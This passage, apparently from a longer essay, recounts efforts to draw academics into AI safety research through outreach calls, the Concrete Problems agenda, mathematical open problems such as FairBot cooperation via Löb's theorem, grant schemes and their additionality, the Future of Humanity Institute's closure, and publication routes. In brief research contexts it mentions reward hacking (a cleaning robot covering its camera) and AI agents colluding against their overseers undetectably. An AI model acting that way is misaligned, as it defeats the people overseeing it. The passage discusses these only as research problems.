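| 2 | Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | 6th |
| 3 | Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | 1st |
| 4 | Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 7th |
| 5 | Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1st |
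| 6 | Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 5th |
| 7 | Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4th |
| 8 | Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 3rd |

The readers tended to prefer technical pieces by machine learning researchers. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. The lowest-ranked material was popular among effective altruists, so Gates and Burns concluded that the community's favourite introductions might be the wrong ones to send to academics.

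The top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the order in between. Steinhardt's piece averaged 5.7 for how much people liked it, and Gates's averaged 5.4, but a commenter calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. The scores may also partly reflect order and reputation, because everyone saw Carlsmith's argument before Cotra's and was shown the authors' names. One of the testers had made the talk that came second.

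A larger problem is that people can like a text without learning from it. The two lowest-rated pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk, and one commenter worried that gentler introductions might win people over to topics less relevant to that risk. Another objected that the whole design seemed to presume that the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work. If knowledgeable researchers reject an argument after hearing it, learning their reasons may be more useful than finding a better way to phrase it. Gates had asked about those reasons in the interviews, and Severin Field later surveyed AI experts about the beliefs behind their scepticism.

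Arkose, a nonprofit, ran the largest recent trial of direct conversation, holding calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. Its staff emailed between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. A typical call lasted 37 minutes and covered catastrophic risks, research directions close to the person's own expertise, and suitable jobs or funding. With professors, Arkose stressed that safety work could win grants and appear at top conferences, according to its comments on the funding site Manifund.

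Arkose reported that 78% of the participants who gave feedback straight after their call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so if none of the others would have agreed, the true share would be about 41%, which is still high. But the participants had all agreed to a call with an AI safety organisation, which most researchers would not do, and how people feel at the end of a call is a poor guide to what they do over the following year. Arkose arranged 179 of the calls by emailing conference authors directly. It asked people about their progress six months later but declined to publish individual successes, for privacy reasons. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise money, and the funders who turned it down gave little or no explanation.

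Gates's interviews and Arkose's calls both lacked a comparison group. Some of the people they reached would have moved towards safety anyway, especially as AI became more capable. An organiser could measure this by inviting volunteers, talking to a randomly chosen half at once and the rest six months later, and comparing what each group had worked on in the meantime. If 15% of people did something new at work after the conversation, as in Gates's follow-up, and 5% did so without it (an invented figure), about 140 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Arkose spoke to more than that in total.

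By 2026, attitudes had changed in at least one discipline, mathematics. In July, OpenAI hired the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, for its safety team. He told Understanding AI that he was using the publicity to direct people into AI safety (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The same summer, an academic mathematician wrote in a LessWrong post, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, that colleagues had met his warnings with incredulous stares a year earlier but now also asked what they should do. He wrote that he had discussed extinction openly, recommended Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and persuaded about 20 people he knew well that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%.

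This seems to contradict Hobbhahn's advice, but the circumstances differed. The mathematician was talking to colleagues and students who trusted him, after AI had begun to solve open problems in their own subject. He expected the method to work less well with people he barely knew. He also had no good answer for colleagues who asked him what to do, a question the other kind of approach is meant to answer.

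### A problem for machine learning researchers

In the summer of 2016 the White House held a series of public symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, recalled that researchers there often insisted that the talks should cover only short-term issues. Anyone who wanted such researchers to work on the safety of advanced AI had to present the subject in a way that didn't require them to accept a forecast first.

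That June Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied one. The paper's authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system, and they listed five research problems. A robot that cleans an office illustrates all of them:

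- Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking: if it earns a reward whenever it sees no mess, it should not simply cover its camera.
- Scalable oversight: it should learn to do what its owner wants even though the owner can check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it may experiment with mopping techniques but should never try a wet mop on an electrical socket.
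- Robustness to distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory, and it should notice the difference.

Any machine learning researcher could recognise these as questions about objectives, rewards and training data, all familiar topics in the field. To study reward hacking, for example, a researcher can build a small simulated room, define a reward that depends on the camera, train an agent with a standard algorithm and measure how often the agent covers the lens. Someone else can propose a better reward and run the same test. The paper suggested experiments for each problem, and OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of training environments.

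The problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were also worth working on whatever one thought about superintelligence. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, noted that they mattered both for near-term systems such as cleaning robots and for higher-stakes uses later. A sceptic could therefore work on side effects to make better robots, while a colleague worked on them because a powerful system that ignored side effects might be catastrophic. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, explained that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and that it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. The authors' standing in that field must have helped, and six years later Hobbhahn still found the paper one of the most useful things to send to an academic.

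The problems were attractive because they were flexible, but this also made it easy to include work that had little to do with safety. Long before anyone called it safety, researchers had studied what happens when real conditions differ from training data. A researcher could therefore list a paper on recognising blurred photographs under the fifth heading even if it didn't address any danger from advanced AI. Hobbhahn noticed this relabelling in conversation.

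### A problem for mathematicians

Mathematicians need alignment problems stated mathematically rather than as experiments with simulated robots. In the early 2010s, MIRI described alignment as more a mathematical problem than a programming one. MIRI researcher Andrew Critch kept meeting mathematicians, logicians and theoretical computer scientists who were curious about what they could contribute, and in 2016 he published *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1*. He chose to present the problems without arguing for their relevance.

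*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey dated 13 September, briefly explains how mathematics is relevant to AI safety. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, wants AI systems whose inner workings people can understand and whose behaviour they can steer, and which cooperate with humans and one another for broadly good ends. He arranges the survey by branch of mathematics so that readers can turn straight to their own. Logicians and game theorists get questions about cooperation, probabilists about an agent's goals and beliefs, algebraists about how networks represent concepts, and analysts and geometers about which of many possible solutions training will find. Each part explains why the subject matters for safety, presents at least one theorem and ends with at least one open problem. A glossary explains the machine learning terms.

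The cooperation section begins with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players must each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

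The situation changes if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and nobody can exploit either of them. But CliqueBot will defect against a program that behaves identically if its code differs by one blank line.

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs because both can be written as numbers. FairBot is safe from exploitation as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true things about what programs do, because FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

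It is much harder to see what happens when FairBot meets a copy of itself. Each program is waiting for a proof about the other, which is waiting for a proof about the first. One might expect both searches to go on forever. Mihály Bárász, Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proved in 2014 that the two programs cooperate. Write S for the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

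1. Suppose that a proof of S exists. Each FairBot works through all possible proofs, so each will eventually find it.
2. A proof that both cooperate also establishes that the opponent cooperates. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, and S is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on simple facts about how the two programs run, and arithmetic can prove those facts. So arithmetic proves the sentence "if S is provable, then S is true".
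4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever arithmetic proves a sentence of this form, it also proves S itself.
5. A proof of S therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

Step 4 is the only surprising step. Löb showed that arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can already prove. One might expect it to prove this for every sentence, as a routine guarantee that its proofs are reliable.

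His proof uses self-reference. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S is true". Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic proves that conditional, and by checking the proof of L it can also prove that L is provable. Together, these prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable too, and by step 3, S is then true. But "if L is provable, then S is true" is what L states, so this reasoning is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and S follows.

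This form of FairBot is impractical because it never stops searching if no proof exists. In a 2019 paper, Critch studied a version that gives up after checking every proof of up to k symbols, and showed that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine's first open problem, MAIS-01, is about how large k must be. Suppose someone has a k-symbol proof of the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, P is then provable too, and the question is how many symbols its shortest proof might need.

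How fast the proof's length grows with k determines whether this kind of cooperation could ever be practical. If the length grew like the square of k, a starting proof of 1,000 symbols would lead to one of about a million, which a computer can handle. If it doubled with each extra symbol, the second proof could have more symbols than the universe has atoms. Levine asks for an upper limit that grows only polynomially, as the square does, with explicit constants. He also asks for an explicit value of k above which two copies of the limited FairBot cooperate. As a first step, he suggests that a student could write two small programs in a weak logical system and record the smallest k at which they cooperate.

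This turns "when will AI agents cooperate?" into a question about the lengths of proofs, which a logician can work on without any view about AI. Other problems in the survey stay closer to the original concern about AI. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right and kept doing so when they moved the coin. MAIS-08 reduces the game to a single line and places the coin at random in a small fraction of the training rounds. The problem is to find how likely a small network is to learn "go right" instead of "go to the coin". Mathematicians know the answer for linear policies, the simplest kind, but not for a network even two units wide.

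### What the translation leaves out

Critics argue that this approach keeps the part of a problem that mathematicians can solve and drops the part that mattered. For example, FairBot decides whether to cooperate by searching for proofs in arithmetic, but modern AI agents are neural networks with enormous numbers of parameters and do not choose their actions this way. The theorem also leaves open whether cooperation between AI systems would be good for people. Levine points out that agents able to read one another could collude against the humans they work for, in ways humans could neither match nor detect. If he gets the efficient bound he asks for, both beneficial cooperation and collusion will become more realistic.

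Commenters on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* made the objection more generally. One said that alignment might look like a mathematical problem but was a philosophical one, and that in practice newcomers could not be directed to the parts that matter. In the longer version of the thread, another said that many of the older mathematical problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. The second commenter added that defining the vague problems precisely takes philosophical progress, and that the resulting problems must still be relevant to AI. Mathematicians who are given a fully defined problem take no part in that work.

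The distortion can spread from individual problems to the whole field. Arb Research tried to include early and hard-to-formalise work in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), but admitted that the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Someone who learns the field from its tidiest problems may think those are the important ones.

Defenders can reply that partial problems still attract people to the field. Critch published his list in response to mathematicians whom his theorems had already attracted. Logical induction, the MIRI result that impressed Open Philanthropy's anonymous reviewer, came out of the same kind of abstract work. Defenders can also argue that a person who spends a year on proof lengths becomes much easier to interest in the harder questions, which is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. One participant in the thread rightly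 asked whether turning alignment into appealing mathematical puzzles had ever led someone to accept the underlying argument or produced obviously useful work. Levine's survey is too recent to settle the question, though Cornell already runs a laboratory in which students and faculty study mathematics for AI safety alongside other topics. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million, also describes some of the research it wants in the language of an established field, such as computational complexity theory.

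The second reply, that other people can check a partial result, has better evidence behind it. While Levine was preparing his problems, he asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to audit them. It found a gap in the proof of Critch's 2019 theorem, which had passed peer review at a leading logic journal, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, and a separate group proved a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. MIRI had once warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers would need long discussions to appreciate its research. Checking a Lean proof requires no such discussion and doesn't depend on the author's credentials. But the proof establishes only that the theorem is true, and people still have to judge whether it matters for AI safety.

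Judgment about which questions to ask is becoming scarce relative to the ability to write and solve problems. Levine reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems for him in one night, and AI models now solve well-posed mathematical problems that specialists failed to solve for decades. If a machine can answer MAIS-01, the survey will be valuable mainly for the mathematicians it interests, who could then help make that judgment. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a proposal to turn existing safety mathematics into computer-checked form, still lists inventing new definitions and conjectures as a speculative extra, to attempt if time allows.

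The mathematician who wrote the LessWrong post, by contrast, called recruiting colleagues to alignment research a stretch goal. He mainly wanted to reach prominent mathematicians who were joining AI companies without having spent five minutes thinking about the possibility of extinction, and to persuade some of them not to go. Giving them a problem about proof lengths can't do this unless the person offering it also explains why anyone wants the answer.

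## Grants, fellowships and university centres

An academic who has found a safety problem worth working on still needs funding. Doctoral students and postdocs do much of the research in a computer science department, so a professor who wants to change topic needs money for people to work on the new one. A grant can also free up a professor's time by paying someone else to teach their courses, or support researchers who don't teach at all. It can pay for computing power, which university researchers need to run experiments on large AI models. More rarely, a donor funds a permanent post by endowing a chair. The donor gives the university a lump sum, and the university pays a professor indefinitely out of the annual return. If the university spends 4% of the endowment each year, a salary of $200,000 requires $5 million.

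The main AI safety funding schemes pay for students, research time and computing, but leave permanent posts to university departments. Departments therefore still decide who becomes a professor, and their standards suit established fields better than new ones.

### The first schemes

Musk's pledge made possible the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, which offered fairly small sums. In *And the winners are…*, Max Tegmark (2015) announced that the 37 winning teams would share about $7 million over three years, an average of about $190,000 each. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists $1.5 million of the $7 million for a new centre on AI strategy under Bostrom at Oxford.

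AI experts reviewed the proposals and a panel made the final choice. Open Philanthropy, which sent representatives to the panel's meeting, came to suspect that the terms had put off some of the best applicants. The organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and a professor with plenty of other funding has little reason to write a long proposal for a small grant. The organisers had also capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university keeps for buildings and administration, at 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether to negotiate this with their universities. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds, which may partly explain why few of the winners worked on deep learning.

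In 2016 Open Philanthropy backed one person on a much larger scale, with a five-year grant of more than $5.5 million for Russell's Berkeley centre. The funder ran no competition. Its staff had discussed the idea with Russell several times and considered him more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety a recognised part of AI research and help interested students learn about it. Open Philanthropy (2016) estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

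Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant with $11,955,246 over five years, partly to train more students. In November 2019 it also recommended $200,000 to support graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019). Another $705,000 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside charity that worked with the centre and hired machine learning researchers itself. A charity can usually hire faster than a university, and Bostrom's institute in Oxford came to wish it could hire that way.

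A fellowship supports a student directly, so the student depends less on a supervisor's grants and can choose a topic more freely. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) announced a first class of seven doctoral students in machine learning, chosen from more than 180 applicants, who were to receive about $1,245,000 in total over five years. Open Philanthropy picked four fellows from 397 applicants in 2021 and eleven fellows the following year. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects central to their research. Asya Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) describes a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other expenses. The fellowship was also open to students who already had funding.

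In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, planned to spend $20 million over two years on research into safe systems with machine learning components. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a team could request up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if it planned to experiment on a real system.

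NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Its philanthropic partners could watch the process and read anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. This separation makes an NSF award more persuasive to outsiders than a grant Open Philanthropy makes on its own judgment, because specialists with no stake in the AI safety community have compared the proposal with competing ones.

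This meant losing control over the subject. In the first year NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, many of them on robots, vehicles, power systems and other machines that act in the physical world. Only a Harvard project's summary mentioned systems like ChatGPT. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes a University of Pennsylvania project in which Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned to train a four-legged robot for search and rescue. They would prepare it for the problems they could foresee, record unforeseen ones once it was working outdoors, and use those records to improve its training. This is clearly safety research, but it is much less clear whether it will help with a system that deceives its operators.

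### The schemes that followed

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies. It offered researchers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and access to computing that universities can rarely afford. DIGIT reported that this included up to £5 million in cloud credits. The institute's alignment researchers could also help grant-holders plan their projects and discuss ideas with them as the work went on.

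The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability. They shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications. By then new partners had raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If all of it went to the 60 projects, they received an average of £450,000 each, several times what the teams of 2015 got.

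The winners included established academics from outside AI safety. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's choices, will apply this work to AI systems. They will ask, for example, when it would be useful to design a system that forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will work on training. A large network can reach many different solutions that fit its training data, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein had already helped develop a method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. The pair will use the grant to test it at a larger scale and find out whether it can steer training towards solutions that behave as intended.

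When the AI Security Institute announced the awards from its fund, the Alignment Project, in February 2026, it expected to open another round that summer. The institute now says on the fund's website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A change like this matters to professors because they normally have to promise doctoral students several years of support.

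Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered two sizes of grant in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI: up to $1 million, and $1 million to $5 million, both for one to three years. Proposals had to address a research agenda written by Schmidt Sciences. Its first question was why models still have goals that fail in new situations despite developers' safety measures. Applicants could also request computing power (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). The call was also posted on LessWrong, as *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, so it reached the AI safety community's own researchers as well as professors.

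An earlier Schmidt Sciences programme on the science of AI safety chose researchers with very different views, including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has become one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, co-author of the sceptical *AI Snake Oil*. A third programme, AI2050, supports individual scholars. In November 2025 it named 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, who can receive more than $18 million between them (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Some of them work on safer models, but others are building AI tools for science and medicine, so not all of the $18 million is safety funding.

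Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has chosen which professors to fund through private discussion and which students to fund through open competition. In the NSF programme, it left the choice to others.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, invites senior researchers to its Alignment Workshops, where they spend a day or two with people from AI companies and governments discussing topics such as interpretability and how to test models for danger. It has held workshops in New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and other cities. *London Alignment Workshop* (2026), the page for the March event, lists six speakers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, Vincent Conitzer of Oxford, and Hobbhahn, the former doctoral student from Tübingen, who now works at Apollo Research. Conitzer and another speaker, Owain Evans, had both led projects in the 2015 grant round. As in Puerto Rico, the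 conversations were off the record unless a speaker chose otherwise. This lets professors voice doubts or unfashionable worries without having them made public. But it also means outsiders can't learn what the guests thought of the arguments, and attendance alone doesn't show that they agreed.

### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Hobbhahn saw researchers relabel their existing work as safety when nobody was paying them to, and a large grant gives them a stronger reason to do it. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI safety should become a respected academic field because academia is how the world tells knowledge from quackery. A commenter named Steven agreed that more useful safety research in universities would be good, but raised the relabelling problem. He suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in the safety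 of advanced AI, the university would spend the money on whatever its professors would have done anyway and "shoehorn the words" into press releases and CVs. He thought a grant to a particular professor, such as Russell, for a particular project was different, because the funder could judge the project on its merits and compare it with projects outside academia.

The worry is that grants may have low additionality, the share of funded work that would not have been done without the funding. Suppose a foundation gives a university $1 million for safety research, and 70% of the work would have gone ahead anyway, on other grants or as part of a professor's salaried job. The grant has then produced only $300,000 of new research, so each dollar of new work has cost the foundation $3.33.

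| How the foundation spends $1 million (all figures invented) | Share that would have happened anyway | New work | Cost of each dollar of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair whose holder mostly continues earlier research | 90% | $100,000 | $10.00 |
| A project led by a well-funded professor | 70% | $300,000 | $3.33 |
| A project led by a postdoc with no other funding | 20% | $800,000 | $1.25 |

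The remaining $700,000 in the second case frees other money, which the professor or the university can spend on something else. If a quarter of it goes to further safety research, the foundation has caused another $175,000 of new work. Steven's objection to the chair is a prediction that universities will spend hardly any of the freed money on safety research.

A named project is easier to check, but a professor with several grants can still propose work that is already half done, or finish a project on someone else's money. A project grant ends after a few years, and its holder may then return to an earlier topic, while an endowed chair can keep a subject in a department for decades. The chair makes a difference if the department hires someone it would otherwise have passed over. The donor normally cannot choose that person, so the terms of the post are important. A chair in "AI" leaves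 the department free to appoint whomever it likes, while a narrow description may leave it with very few candidates.

NSF tried to deal with relabelling by refusing to consider proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks, such as higher accuracy. That rule keeps out the crudest cases, but it doesn't show whether the remaining projects needed the money. Matni told Mallon that people were already doing versions of what he and Pappas proposed "ad hoc all over the place", and that the grant was a chance to make the process systematic. Some of that work would have happened without NSF, though the systematic version might not have.

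Before funding the Berkeley centre, Open Philanthropy considered what work its grant would add. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He was committed to safety and would certainly have kept working on it. But Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other likely donor. The grant would therefore mostly add the work of students and colleagues who joined because of the centre. Open Philanthropy was less confident about the 2015 competition, where it thought some winners would probably have found money elsewhere. It did not consider this a major concern, partly because it also wanted the field's first competition to succeed and did not want rejection to discourage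 good applicants.

The simplest way for a funder to find out whether research depends on its grant is to ask applicants. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which makes grants of £50,000 to £200,000, asks for proposals for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", but every applicant has a reason to claim that theirs qualifies.

Following up rejected applicants would give better evidence of how much funded work would have happened without the grant. The AI Security Institute turned down 41 of the proposals it had shortlisted for the Alignment Project. If it found after two years that those applicants had done 40% of the work they proposed, it could estimate that about 40% of the work it funded would have happened anyway. This estimate would probably be too low, because the winners had stronger proposals and could have found other money more easily.

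A funder could remove that bias by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers could not rank. The NeurIPS experiments suggest there would be plenty. If 20 proposals lost the draw and 8 went ahead anyway, the estimate would again be 40%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The funder would need to pool several rounds to get a more precise estimate. To catch relabelling, it would also have to examine the work itself. It could give independent specialists papers that each professor wrote before and after the grant, with the dates and acknowledgements removed, and ask which addressed a danger from advanced AI. If the specialists saw no difference, the grant had probably changed only the label.

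A funder that picks the best proposals will tend to pick the least additional ones, because the most impressive applicants can usually get money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's fellows are a likely example, since a student who can beat several hundred others can usually find another way to pay for a doctorate. The fellowship may still have changed what they worked on. The usefulness of the research matters as well as its additionality. If the well-funded professor in the table does research three times as useful per dollar as the postdoc's, the professor's $300,000 of new work is worth slightly more than the postdoc's $800,000.

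### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2024

A donor can also avoid relabelling by funding a centre whose director chooses the topics. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute worked this way at Oxford for 19 years. Its subjects were so unlike those of the philosophers around it that its research was clearly not work they would have done anyway.

The institute owed its existence to Oxford. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of that funded Bostrom's group for three years. Sandberg reports that about 60% of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came through the Oxford school named after Martin. Oxford also gave it doctoral students from nearly every academic division, from engineering to zoology, and made its work on human extinction more respectable. In a 2018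 poem, Bostrom wrote that the group's odd habits were safe from ridicule in a place where people still wore mortar boards.

Martin's money mainly gave researchers time. Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that they had no duty to teach and, as the institute grew, came under less pressure to publish in the usual journals. But most had contracts of two or three years, and the institute offered only about 30% of them an extension. Sandberg defends this, saying that Oxford makes it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone and that short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people.

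After the success of *Superintelligence*, money stopped being the institute's main constraint. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the donation behind the second grant was the largest that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff and had outgrown the faculty responsible for it, which still had to approve its appointments and process its grants. The institute's administrators jokingly defined a unit of work, "the Oxford", as reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Appointing a senior researcher from another discipline was nearly impossible.

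In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent. Jan Kulveit, who had led a project forecasting the spread of COVID-19, found a donor willing to pay for forecasts for the whole world. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because he wanted to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. The junior researchers left as their contracts ran out. The AI governance team, the institute's largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

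Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the university had meant to throttle the institute. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff annoyed the university in small ways, such as travelling without risk assessments, and the faculty once ended up paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the scheme for training young researchers, resigned in 2021. He told Bostrom in a letter that he had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Sandberg concedes that the institute did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept an informal structure that suited a small group for too long.

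Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the underlying cause was that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute offers some support for this view. It was in the same faculty and also asked very large questions, but it wrote more conventional papers, and it was still open when Ough wrote. This one comparison cannot show whether the papers, the paperwork or the personalities made the difference.

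In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. He told Ough that the university had denied any link between the email and the closure, and had said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it.

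Late in 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed on 16 April 2024. In its parting statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times, "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research," and added that Oxford recognised the institute's important contribution and that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue its work.

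Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020. Its senior staff had looked for ways to save it, including moving to the physics department or leaving Oxford altogether. They hesitated to leave because they valued the connection with the university.

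## Publishing in conferences, journals and forums

When safety researchers outside universities finish a piece of work, they face a version of the conflict that Bowerman saw at Oxford between prestigious papers and useful ideas. They can post the work on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a companion site where only approved members can post. They can also write it up as a paper and upload it as a preprint, or submit it to a conference or journal for peer review. They can do all of these in turn, but each step takes time they could spend on the next project, and much alignment research has appeared only on forums.

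### What each route offers

| Route | Time before others can read it | Who checks it | Credit toward an academic career | Weight with officials and journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Minutes | Anyone who chooses to comment | Very little | Little, unless they already trust the author |
| Preprint | Days | Moderators, who check mainly that it looks like research | Some, chiefly through citations | Some |
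| Workshop paper | Weeks or months | A few reviewers, lightly | A little | Little |
| Conference paper | Months, unless the author also posts a preprint | Several unpaid reviewers working to a deadline | High in machine learning | High |
| Journal article | Months or years, with the same exception | A few reviewers, often over several rounds | High in most other fields | High |

Posting on a forum is the fastest way to publish and, at its best, also gets work checked most openly. One LessWrong user who had moved there from neuroscience considered the site far superior to a journal, because experts mostly discuss journal articles in private, while forum readers raise objections in public and the author can answer them there. But nobody has to comment, and the organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, complain that forums and preprint servers seldom provide deep expert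 review of anything except the most popular work. At a conference, several people at least read each paper, even if hurriedly. Peer reviewers also make mistakes, as the referees of Critch's 2019 theorem did.

According to *You should go to ML conferences*, a post addressed to the AI safety community, some of the main results at a conference are old and well known by the time they are presented. The post still recommended going, because a visitor can find useful papers that nobody on the forums has noticed and question their authors in person about hidden assumptions and failed experiments.

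Academic employers give most credit to peer-reviewed work. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), a philosophy blog post, describes how a journal's reputation can partly create the quality it is supposed to indicate, because researchers send what they think is their best work to the most prestigious journals and some reviewers apply higher standards there. The blogger doubts that journals are good guides to quality, but warns that avoiding peer review altogether can count against a researcher. A computer science hiring panel may therefore see someone with fifty admired forum posts as having no publications.

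Officials and journalists have similar habits. The journal's organisers say that public communication about AI risk favours peer-reviewed research, so workshop papers are seldom much use for that purpose. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, describes what happens when *Nature* or *Science* is about to publish an article. Journalists receive advance copies under embargo, university press officers prepare, and the author's phone rings all day. Forum posts get no comparable publicity. But an official who has to decide next month what to do about a new AI model can't wait for a journal article, and may get more from a preprint by an organisation the government already trusts.

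Preprints seem like a good compromise, since other researchers can read them immediately and cite them easily. Forum users disagree about how hard it is to get a post onto arXiv. One said that a post already written like a paper could go up in less than an hour. Another replied that arXiv's moderators had said they didn't want forum posts. Others thought the moderators had mostly rejected hasty conversions. One researcher who had thoroughly rewritten two pieces of forum work as preprints found the effort clearly worthwhile.

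In October 2026, arXiv capped individual submissions at two papers a month. Few people finish that many, but the cap would restrict anyone who took up a LessWrong user's earlier suggestion to work full-time turning the best forum research into papers.

### Krueger's argument for legible work

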